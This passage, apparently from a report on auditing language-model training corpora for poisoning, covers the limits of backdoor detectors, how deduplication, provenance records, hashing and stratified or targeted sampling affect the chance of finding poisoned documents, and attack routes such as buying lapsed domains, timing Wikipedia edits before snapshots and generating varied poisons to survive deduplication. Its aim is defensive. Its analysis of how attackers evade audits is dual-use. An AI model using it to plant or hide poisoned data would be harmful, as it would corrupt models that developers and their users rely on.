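Some detectors come with guarantees that hold under stated conditions. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a preliminary image classifier on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how much the predictions change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so predictions change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. *RPP* sets the cut-off using separate images known to be clean, which makes it possible to bound the false-positive rate, and proves a condition under which the method is certain to detect a poison. The guarantee requires clean reference data and a preliminary model that has already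 learned the backdoor.

Their tests also show that detectors without guarantees can fail when the data is very uneven. They varied the class sizes in a set of handwritten digits. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, three earlier detectors caught 62%, 88% and 99% of the poisoned examples. When it was 200 times the size, each caught at most 0.1%. Web text is also very uneven, though it has no such classes.

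Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what any detector could achieve. In their setup, a dataset is equally likely to be clean or to contain poison, and the detector must say which. A coin flip is wrong half the time. They first consider a detector that knows exactly what both clean data and poison look like, as probability distributions. Let d be the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With K poisons expected in the dataset, the detector's probability of error is at least

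1/2 − Kd/2.

With 250 poisons, even this ideal detector can't reach an error of 5% unless d, the difference between the poisons and clean text, is at least 0.36%. The limit hardly matters for a backdoor with an invented trigger phrase, because almost no clean text contains the phrase and d is close to 100%. Anyone who knew the phrase could find every poison with a text search.

A real auditor doesn't know the phrase, so Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that is given the exact clean distribution but no information about the poison except that d is large. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than a coin flip for some clean distribution and some attack. The same limit applies to detectors with less information.

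One way to see why is to imagine clean documents spread evenly over a huge set of possibilities, and poisoned ones drawn from a secret subset of that set. If the subset is large enough that no document repeats, a poisoned dataset looks exactly as random as a clean one. Repeats appear only when the size of the dataset reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. Even documents only ten tokens long, with 50,000 possible tokens, would have about 10^47 possibilities. By the researchers' formula, a detector that errs a quarter of the time would then need around 10^23 documents when the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by a tenth, while the Olmo 3 mix has about 4 × 10^9.

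The theorem rules out a universal detector that works for every kind of clean data and every attack, but Pichler and colleagues stress that it does not rule out detecting particular attacks in particular data. Real text is also far from evenly spread, and an attacker can't choose what the rest of the web looks like. In practice, any detector that works must make assumptions about the attack, whether or not they are stated. Pichler and colleagues also note that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, so it was unknown how often they would flag a clean one.

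*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that, in a simplified setting, a developer can't avoid the difficulty of detecting poisons by using a training method that is unaffected by them. In this setting, a learner sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker adds a mark to some spam messages and labels them as ordinary. The mark never changes whether a message is really spam, and the learner is given the full set of marks the attacker might use.

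They prove that if a filter removes enough poisons while keeping nearly all the clean examples, a developer can train a classifier that resists every mark in the set. Conversely, a developer could use any training method that resists the marks to build such a filter, so no such method can exist where adequate filtering is impossible. The two problems are nearly equivalent in the amount of data they need.

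The same framework shows why a fixed number of poisons can work. A backdoor is possible exactly when the class of models has spare capacity, meaning it can fit a pattern outside the clean data while still getting the clean data right. The number of poisons sufficient for success then depends on how complex the models are and how reliable the attack must be, not on the amount of clean data. Manoj and Blum proved this four years before Souly and colleagues observed a near-constant number of poisons in language models.

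The equivalence requires poisons to make up no more than a third of the data in one direction and a sixth in the other, which a web corpus would easily satisfy. It also assumes that the learner knows the possible triggers, that every poison has a wrong label, and that a limited amount of data is enough to identify a robust classifier. Pretraining documents have no labels, and nobody has a list of every phrase that could serve as a trigger. The proof therefore doesn't show that a language model can resist backdoors only if its developer can filter out the poisons, though it gives a reason to doubt that robust training would be easier than filtering.

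## What does deduplication remove?

Deduplication compares documents with one another, whereas a filter checks each one separately. It can therefore catch poisoned text that looks harmless, without a description of the attack, if the attacker used the same text more than once. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, calls "duplicate" poorly defined. The word can mean an identical document, a document that differs only in its header or footer, or a mostly original page with boilerplate that also appears on thousands of others. Deduplication's effect on poisoning depends on which of these the software looks for.

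### How software recognises a copy

The strictest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts always produce the same number. The software hashes every document and keeps one for each hash value. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 128-bit hashes, long enough that two different texts among 38.7 billion would almost never share one by accident. But changing even one comma produces an unrelated hash, so exact hashing misses edited copies.

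MinHash tolerates small edits. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and measures how many two documents share. For example, the sentence "The museum opens at nine and closes at five on weekdays" has eleven words, which make seven five-word shingles. Changing "five" to "six" affects three of them. The two versions then share four of ten distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.4. In a 500-word page, the same edit would affect only five of 496 shingles, and the similarity would be 0.98.

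Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so MinHash gives each one a compact signature. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain the settings behind FineWeb, an open English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They apply 112 hash functions to every shingle and store the smallest value from each function. The smallest value across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, so the two stored values agree with a probability equal to the similarity, s. The two museum sentences would agree on about 45 of the 112. The researchers then divide the values into 14 groups of eight, and treat two documents as duplicates if all eight agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

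1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

This gives 0.9% for the museum sentences, 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 77% for 0.75 and 98.8% for 0.85, so the threshold is gradual and centers on a similarity of around 0.75. If documents A and B both match C, all three join one cluster, and the software keeps one document from each cluster at random.

Embedding-based matching looks for passages with similar meaning by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces for each passage, as the CLIP scan did for pictures. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes this step for a set of FineWeb documents about manufacturing. The team removed near-copies with MinHash, split the remaining documents into 512-token pieces, grouped the pieces by embedding and discarded those that were too close together. The two steps removed about 80% of the documents. Embedding-based matching can catch a paraphrase, which shares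 few shingles with its original, but it may also discard independent articles that report the same facts.

### What happens to 250 poisoned documents

If an attacker publishes one text 250 times under different titles, MinHash deduplication across the whole corpus leaves one copy. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a single copy should have no effect. To keep 250 poisoned documents after deduplication, the attacker needs 250 substantially different texts.

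That requirement is easier to meet than it once was, because language models produce varied text cheaply. Ettinger and colleagues drew Olmo 3's midtraining data from a pool that includes 972 million machine-written question-and-answer documents from a single source. At $10 per million tokens, generating 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used would cost about $4.

Document-level deduplication also can't detect poisoned pages that share only a short string. Two 500-word pages with one ten-word phrase in common share six of their 986 distinct five-word shingles, a similarity of 0.6%. At FineWeb's settings, the chance of matching them is less than one in 10^16. If the phrase has only three words, the pages share no shingles. Embedding-based deduplication presumably misses these pairs too, since a few words hardly change what a page is about. Lowering the threshold far enough to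 catch them would merge huge numbers of unrelated pages. Consistent with this, Graf and colleagues found that document-level deduplication did not change how much of their planted comment text survived.

Much larger overlaps can also survive deduplication. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) deduplicated a corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts with MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, then checked 2,944 sampled documents and found that about 6% were still at least half contained in the rest of the corpus.

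Deduplication can also destroy evidence of poisoning. A cluster of 250 near-identical pages is suspicious, but after the software discards 249 of them, an auditor sees one ordinary-looking document. Clusters that large were fairly uncommon in C4, a web corpus of 360 million documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that most of C4's near-duplicate clusters, 1.8 million, were pairs, while 280 had more than 5,000 members. If the developer had kept a record of the clusters, an auditor could read one document from every cluster above some size. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identity and size.

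### One copy per snapshot

Deduplication removes copies only if the software compares them. Penedo and colleagues first compared each Common Crawl snapshot with all the others, working back from the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

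They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models. They suspect that the benefit comes mainly from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters smaller than about 100 can do harm. A developer who follows this reasoning has little reason to look for a text that appears a few dozen times over the years.

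Hugging Face, which publishes FineWeb, still appears to deduplicate each snapshot separately. It added six snapshots in a 2025 release, and *ManufactuBERT*, from late that year, describes the corpus as a set of individually deduplicated snapshots with many duplicates left. A page that stays online can therefore enter FineWeb once for every snapshot that captures it. Common Crawl (2026) reports that about 70% of the pages in its February crawl were return visits. In Olmo 3's data, Ettinger and colleagues removed 24% of the documents as exact copies within a snapshot and another 43% as copies across snapshots. By those figures, each distinct text appeared in an average of 2.3 snapshots.

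So 250 poisoned documents in a corpus like FineWeb could come from only 25 pages, if each page appears in ten snapshots. But ten copies of one text may affect a model less than ten different texts would.

Developers have tried to remove repeated captures of the same web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes keeping a list of addresses already used and dropping later captures of them. Penedo and colleagues also tried keeping one document per address, but this removed 71.5% of the tokens and made the models worse.

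Builders of other recent corpora compare documents more widely. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset whose builders pooled all their sources for each language before matching documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check across the whole training mix that ends by counting how many words must change to turn one document into the other. Beam's developers accept some false matches in return for speed. The table shows how many of 250 near-copies could remain if their wording varied slightly and they were spread evenly across the corpus.

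| Corpus | Where the software compares near-copies | Near-copies that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | within each snapshot | one per snapshot |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | within each collection | one per collection |
| Olmo 3 | within each of 32 parts of the corpus | 32 |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | across all sources in a language | one |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | across the whole training mix | one |

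Some developers add repetition back after deduplication. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times in Olmo 3's training mix, so a poisoned page that scored well could appear several times. The *Fine PT-PT Web* software can restore some of the repetition by giving more weight, up to a cap, to documents from larger duplicate clusters. With this weighting, copying a text still increases its influence after deduplication.

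### Counting repeated strings

Document-level matching misses a shared phrase, but software that counts repeated strings across the corpus can find it. One way to do this is with a suffix array, which Lee and colleagues explain with the word "banana". The software lists every ending of the word and sorts the list alphabetically, which gives a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts endings that begin the same way next to each other, so "ana" next to "anana" shows that "ana" occurs twice. For a corpus, the software joins all the documents into one long text and sorts the endings that start at each position. A single pass down the sorted list then finds every repeated string. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred 61,036 times in C4, even though the dataset's builders had already removed duplicates.

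The array needs 8 bytes per token, or about 47 terabytes for the 5.9 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix. Developers therefore split a corpus into parts and search each one separately, which misses text whose copies are in different parts. They also remove only repeats far longer than a trigger phrase, at least 50 tokens for Lee and colleagues and 500 bytes for Olmo 3.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) describe a method that takes less compute and covers the whole corpus in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It cuts documents at line breaks and sentence ends, hashes each piece and counts how often each hash occurs. It keeps fewer copies of a string the longer and more frequent the string is. By their formula, the method would keep only one copy of a sentence that occurs 250 times, as long as the sentence is part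 of a repeated passage of at least 100 characters. But because it matches whole pieces, it would miss a trigger phrase that appears in 250 different sentences.

An auditor could use the same counts to list repeated strings for review instead of deleting them. The list would not be useful, though, because many harmless strings recur about as often as the poison. After removing near-duplicate documents, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that sentences occurring more than 20 times still made up 16.7% of the text. Most of the frequent strings they inspected were page templates, navigation text, licence notices and adverts.

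They don't give a figure for strings that occur about 250 times, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. For sentences, the share of text at each frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency raised to the power 1.5. This curve comes within two percentage points of the shares they report for repeated sentences. If it holds at higher frequencies and a sentence averages 25 tokens, a corpus of a trillion tokens contains about 1.5 million different sentences that each occur 200 to 300 times.

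Reading every sentence on the list at ten seconds each would take about 4,200 hours and cost $125,000. A corpus of that size holds about a billion documents, and a random sample would need 12 million of them to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of 250 poisons. Reading that sample would take 200,000 hours. The list would also show every copy of a suspicious sentence instead of just one. An auditor who doesn't know K would need a wider range, though, and including every sentence that occurs at least 100 times would raise the total to about nine million. Counting websites instead of occurrences would remove navigation text and notices that belong to a single site, but not licences, adverts or popular quotations.

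The estimate covers whole sentences. If the poisons share only a phrase of a few words, the auditor has to count short phrases instead. The list of repeated phrases would be much longer, and most of its entries would be everyday expressions. If the auditor already suspects a particular phrase, looking it up in an index is far easier than reading the list.

### A smaller corpus to audit

Deduplication also leaves fewer documents to check. It cut Olmo 3's web data by three quarters. If 250 distinct poisoned documents survived, a random sample would need 115 million documents instead of 460 million for a 95% chance of including one. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 10 million documents instead of 39 million. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a larger reduction for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion.

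The auditor can get this benefit by reading each distinct text only once, even if the developer trains on the copies. Matching documents by their text is safer than matching them by address, since a page may change between snapshots but keep the same address. The saving depends on the poisons being distinct. If each poisoned text had as many copies as the average clean one, deduplication would reduce K and N by the same factor, and the auditor would need to read as many documents as before.

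## What does knowing where the data came from add?

A list of addresses doesn't reliably describe what a corpus contains, because a page can change while its address stays the same. Provenance is the fuller record of a document's source, its collection date and any changes since. An auditor can use it to find documents that changed after a check and to decide which parts of a corpus to read most closely, but it doesn't show whether a document is harmful.

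### Links whose contents change

Some datasets are too large, too private or too legally awkward to distribute whole, so their publishers release a list of web addresses and each user downloads the contents. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of 408 million links to pictures, each with a caption. The pictures at those addresses may have changed by the time a user downloads them, months or years after the publisher made the list. In what Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces the contents during that time. This is possible because domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, somebody else can take over the name and control what its addresses return.

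In August 2022 the researchers counted the pictures hosted on expired domains that were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000). To test whether so few could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of it), kept the captions and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. A random sample would need 1.2 million pictures to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 1,000.

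Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets' URL lists and returned an error to every request. In six months, they logged more than 800 downloads of these datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also used provenance to check whether anyone had already done so. They still had the originals for CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, so they looked for domains whose pictures had changed since the release and whose ownership also seemed to have changed. Among domains with more than ten pictures, only three met both conditions, few enough for a person to investigate. A speculator had bought one and filled it with adverts. The other two had the same owners as before, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the pictures.

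LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers had no original images, only numerical representations of them. Five months after its release, 175 million pictures had changed, across 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is evidence against a large attack, but it can't rule out a handful of malicious domains among four million.

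### What a hash proves

The defence against split-view poisoning uses hashes, as exact deduplication does. The publisher hashes each picture when collecting it and lists the hash beside the link. The user's software hashes what it downloads and discards anything that doesn't match. Unlike deduplication, this defence needs a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

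A match proves that the file is byte for byte the one the publisher hashed, but not that it was harmless, because a file that was already poisoned at collection also has a valid hash. A publisher who hashes files at release instead of at collection could also certify a file that was replaced in between. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

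Hashing takes little compute, but it discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched copies from 2018. The check would catch every later replacement, but it would also discard 62% of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them presumably because a website had resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash, which stays almost the same when a picture is resized, would keep more of them but lose most of the protection, since attackers can design a picture to match.

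Before Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, few datasets came with hashes. Two small face datasets had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. One LAION release had hashes of each link and caption, which would still match if the picture behind the link changed. After the warning, CC3M, its larger successor CC12M and four LAION lists added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

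Hash checking still depends on the person downloading. About 77% of the requests to the researchers' domains seemed to come from one program, img2dataset, and the researchers added an option to it that verifies SHA-256 hashes. According to the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the program stores a hash of every picture it downloads but compares it with the publisher's only if the user asks. The page suggests the comparison for those who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the discarded pictures are still good.

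Text corpora such as FineWeb avoid the problem after publication because they distribute the text itself. They are still vulnerable during the crawl, when nobody has an earlier approved version to compare the text with.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia publishes a full snapshot twice a month, and many corpora take their Wikipedia text from these snapshots. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues showed that the copying follows a predictable schedule and named this weakness frontrunning. They estimated from public edit records that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These are upper estimates because the calculation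 leaves out bans on vandals and limits on how fast one person can edit.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker doesn't know when to make a bad edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove one, so the chance of copying an article during that time is about 2.5/24, which protects 89.5% of articles if the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as many as a five-minute delay. Both defences require little beyond time. Neither helps much with neglected articles, languages with few editors, or an edit that looks correct to every reader.

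Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia before publishing. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, still described the snapshots as happening at known times and recommended that collectors use both defences. Corpus builders don't need to wait for Wikipedia, because the site publishes the time of every edit. They could check each article's later history and drop any version that an editor reversed within a day or so of the snapshot.

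### Reading more where poisons are likelier

Provenance also lets an auditor divide a corpus into strata by source and read some of them more heavily than others. Suppose stratum h holds N_h documents, K_h of them poisoned, and the auditor reads n_h at random. By the same reasoning as for a whole corpus, the chance of drawing none of its poisons is about exp(−n_h K_h/N_h). The auditor misses everything only by missing in every stratum, so these chances multiply, and the detection probability is

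1 − exp(−Σ n_h K_h/N_h),

where Σ means the sum over all strata.

If the auditor reads the same share of every stratum, n_h/N_h equals n/N and the sum is nK/N, exactly as for a simple random sample. Dividing the corpus therefore saves reading only if the auditor knows where poisons are more concentrated. Suppose 23 contractors each supplied about 100,000 of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples and one of them planted 250 poisons. An auditor who knows which contractor to suspect has to read 1,190 of its examples to find a poison. An auditor who doesn't know has to read 1,190 from each contractor, or 27,000 in all, the same as without the division.

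The comment pages that Graf and colleagues studied make up 3.4% of crawled pages, which would be 8.8 million documents in a corpus of 260 million. If all 250 poisoned documents were on those pages, reading about 105,000 of the pages at random would give the same chance of finding one as reading 3.1 million documents from the whole corpus. One person could read the 105,000 in under a year.

This is only an illustration, and the 3.4% describes pages before filtering. Of the 372,883 pages with comments that Graf and colleagues broke down by platform, 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. Restricting the stratum to those pages would cut the reading to about 24,000 pages. But a narrower guess about where the poison is would be more likely to be wrong, because anyone can open an account on many of the other sites.

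The table shows how many documents an auditor must sample, depending on what they know, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. It assumes that whoever reads the sample recognises every poisoned document in it.

| What the auditor knows | Documents to read |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 3.1 million |
| All the poisons are on pages with comments | 105,000 |
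| 80% of the poisons are on pages with comments | 130,000 |
| There is an 80% chance that all the poisons are on pages with comments, and a 20% chance that none are | 1.6 million |
| All the poisons are on pages that take comments without an account | 24,000 |

The two rows with 80% describe very different cases. If an attacker scatters a fifth of the poisons elsewhere, the auditor loses little, because 200 remain in the stratum. If there is one chance in five that the attacker used another route altogether, reading comment pages alone cannot give more than an 80% chance of finding a poisoned example, however many the auditor reads. The smallest sample that gives a 95% chance then contains about 220,000 comment pages and 1.4 million other documents.

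A wrong guess about the source also gives false comfort. If the poisons came through lapsed domains, reading 105,000 comment pages has no chance of finding one, whereas reading 105,000 documents sampled from the whole corpus would have had about a 10% chance. A report of "105,000 documents read, nothing found" doesn't show which sample was used.

Auditors of physical inventories also face this trade-off. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes clients who object when auditors ask to inspect 300 of 1,000 items to show that no more than ten are defective. It argues that the standard calculation ignores what the auditors already know about the inventory, and that using this knowledge can cut the sample considerably. It also stresses that inspectors make mistakes, and that auditors who don't know how those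 mistakes affect the sample size may give up their safety margin to save money.

In a corpus, readers miss poisons too, and the record may also place a document in the wrong stratum. If a stratum is a share w of the corpus, truly contains a share q of the poisons, and the reader's sensitivity is s, the rule of three becomes

n ≈ 3wN/(qsK).

For example, if the software that detects comments misses half of the poisoned pages, the 105,000 becomes 210,000. The stratum stops being worth special attention when q falls to w, which here means it holds only eight or nine of the 250 poisons.

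Disease surveillance has the same structure. *Using auxiliary information to improve wildlife disease surveillance (2014)*, published by the US Geological Survey, argues that information about risk factors can almost always improve on a simple random sample of animals. Unlike attackers, though, infected animals don't choose their group to avoid testing. An attacker who knows that auditors concentrate on comments can choose another route, ideally the stratum they sample at the lowest rate. Against an attacker who knows the whole plan, it is safest to read the same fraction of every stratum, as a simple random sample does on average. Uneven sampling makes sense to the extent that some routes are much easier for attackers than others, or that the attacker doesn't know the plan.

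### Drawing websites instead of pages

Web addresses in provenance records also let an auditor pick websites at random and read one random page from each. An auditor might try this because one attacker's poisons may be on the same site. If the sites that hold the poisons are smaller than average, this method finds them sooner than drawing documents at random, because every site is equally likely to be picked regardless of its size. If those sites are larger than average, it takes longer.

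Common Crawl's August 2026 archive averages 53 pages per host. The table assumes a corpus of 260 million documents from 5 million sites, an average of 52 pages per site. The target is again a 95% chance of reading at least one of 250 poisoned documents.

| Where the poisons are | Reads when drawing documents | Reads when drawing one page per site |
|---|---|---|
| 250 sites with a single page each | 3.1 million | 60,000 |
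| 5 sites of 50 pages, all poisoned | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |
| 1 site of 250 pages, all poisoned | 3.1 million | 4.75 million |
| 1 page on each of 250 sites with 10,000 pages | 3.1 million | not reachable |

In the last row, visiting each of the 5 million sites once would have only a 2.5% chance of landing on a poisoned page. Poisoned comments on popular sites would probably be distributed this way, so drawing sites would be a bad way to look for them. Drawing sites works well when an attacker sets up many small websites. Drawing documents gives the same chance in every row, which is a strong reason to make it the default and to draw sites only as an addition.

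Clustering matters more after auditors find the first poisoned page, because its address helps them find the others only if they are on the same site.

LAION removed links that might lead to illegal material from its image list and published the revised list, Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion captioned links. Anyone with a dataset derived from the older list can compare it with the new one and delete what LAION removed. Comparing lists works when the link itself is the problem. If somebody swapped the picture at a link for a few weeks, only people who downloaded it during those weeks have the bad version, so a useful record also needs the date and hash of what each person received.

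### What official guidance asks for

The guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends keeping training data in a database where every change adds a new entry signed by the person who made it, so that nobody can alter the data without leaving a trace. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop and audit the data for modifications. Curators should publish a hash for every item and periodically download the items again to see whether they have changed. Buyers of data or models should consider demanding a formal certification that the provider knows of no compromised material.

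| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one the publisher hashed | Whether the file was already poisoned |
| Digital signature | Who approved this version | Whether that person was honest, or noticed anything wrong |
| Log that only grows | Every change since the first entry | Anything that happened before it |
| Content credentials, signed data attached to a media file | Who made the file and how they edited it | Whether its content is true |
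| Provider's certification | The provider knows of no compromised data | Poisons that nobody has found |

These measures suit purchased fine-tuning data, because the developer deals with a few suppliers and can insist on signatures. NSA and its partners concede that the measures work poorly for web crawls, which have no trusted curator and no approved original to hash. For crawls, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it yet. They call filtering malicious data from web-scale collections a best-effort task and say they can't yet prescribe exact methods.

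Their suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers a small number of poisons, so that the model forgets them, now looks weaker. Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that the number of poisons an attack needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, which suggests that a larger corpus is not a defence in itself. Clean data that comes after the poison may still help.

None of this is compulsory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to apply the guidance. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, not the laboratories that build pretraining corpora.

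There is little evidence on how many organisations keep track of their training data. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), a post by a security company, claims that after an attack most organisations couldn't say which data they had trained on. It proposes short fingerprints of whole datasets that could go into an inventory of an AI system's parts. The company has a tool to promote, and the post cites no survey to support its claim. But the claim is plausible, because people have published image hashes that then mostly went unchecked.

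### Missing records and trusted sources

Provenance helps only where someone recorded it. The agencies list missing metadata as a security risk in itself and advise developers to check records for gaps before training. For an old corpus, the gaps may be permanent, because nobody can recover what a URL held on the day of the crawl. An auditor can still treat documents without records as a separate stratum and read more of them. That is reasonable if attackers tend to avoid leaving traceable records, though most gaps probably come from careless record-keeping.

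A more serious objection is that a trusted source can change owners or accept edits from strangers. Whoever buys a lapsed domain also gets the reputation its former owner earned. Wikipedia would probably be among the first sources on anyone's trusted list, but it is also one of the two that Carlini and colleagues showed how to exploit. It may be worth reading more of a reputable source than its size suggests. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data, which would be about 174,000 articles in a corpus of 260 million. If all 250 poisons were there, a random sample of about 2,100 articles would have a 95% chance of including one, and an auditor can read that many in a week.

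The publisher of a dataset can also be compromised. Hashes give no protection if the same person controls both the files and the list of hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every address, caption and hash, like the logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Somebody would then notice if a publisher gave one customer a different dataset from everyone else. The log still wouldn't reveal a poison that every customer received.

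Excluding everything without a trustworthy source would be simpler, but it would remove most of the data. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3 and, according to Graf and colleagues, all of those in FineWeb. The agencies suggest trusting only what many sites repeat, but this would remove nearly as much text. The rule makes some sense for a caption that should match a picture, but most useful prose appears only once, and deduplication deletes the extra copies of the rest. Spam that appears on thousands of sites would also pass the test.

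Removing only the risky parts of a page loses far less data. Graf and colleagues propose extraction software that separates comments from a page's main text, so developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. They also suggest comparing captures of the same page from different crawls and flagging pages where new comments have appeared. Common Crawl mostly revisits pages it has captured before, so an earlier capture often exists. Neither measure would catch an attacker who owns the whole site.

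Discarding anonymous pages would do the most harm in languages with little text online, where developers have the least to spare. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily fill a large share of the available text in such a language. Developers there also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, whose snapshots Carlini and colleagues found easier to poison in 22 of the other languages they studied than in English.

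## How can an audit be aimed rather than random?

In a targeted audit, the auditor uses a clue to choose which documents to inspect instead of drawing them at random. A weak form uses provenance records to read more from some sources than others. Stronger clues include a list of items already known to be bad, a suspicious phrase, an odd pattern in the corpus's metadata, and strange behaviour in the trained model. Any of these can cut the reading from millions of documents to a few hundred, but the auditor needs the clue and a way to follow it beforehand.

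### Lists of known items

The best-documented targeted audit of a web-scale dataset looked for illegal images, not poison. LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report from the Stanford Internet Observatory. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

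If 1,008 were the true total, one link in 5.8 million would lead to such an image. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 17 million links for a 95% chance of including one. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Stanford examined more than 32 million entries. A random sample of 32 million would have contained five or six of the confirmed images on average, so the targeted search found about 180 times as many.

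Thiel described the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The team first checked links suggested by an outside tip, but none matched anything in PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team then checked links with telling keywords in their captions and links that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably unsafe, and some of these matched. PhotoDNA allowed about five lookups a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years.

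LAION later checked every entry in the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, plus a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It did this without opening any pictures because it had computed their hashes in 2023 as a defence against poisoning. Thiel's list matched 1,714 of the links, and the other 522 matched only the organisations' lists. LAION suspects that most of the links Stanford had not confirmed were dead by then.

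Thiel guessed that the dataset contained two to five times as many such images as he had found, while LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound. But that bound covers only exact copies of images the organisations had on record. Thiel also used a classifier to look for images that were not on any list, and outside parties confirmed some of the ones it found.

Nobody seems to keep a comparable register of poisoned documents. Matching can still help when the source is known, as when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb for pages from an anti-crawler tool. But it can't find poison that an attacker newly wrote for a particular attack.

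### Searching the whole corpus for a phrase

An auditor who knows a trigger phrase can find every document that contains it with a text search. Reading through trillions of tokens for each query would be slow, so search tools build a suffix array beforehand. This is the sorted list of endings shown earlier for "banana", and it puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to one another. To find the first occurrence, the software compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 comparisons. A second search finds the last occurrence, and the two positions give the count.

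In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a suffix array for the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. A full suffix array can take up several times as much disk space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the space needed by using an FM-index, which keeps only a fraction of the sorted list of text endings and stores the letter that comes before every ending.

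| Ending of "banana", in order | Letter before it |
|---|---|
| a | n |
| ana | n |
| anana | b |
| banana | none |
| na | a |
| nana | a |

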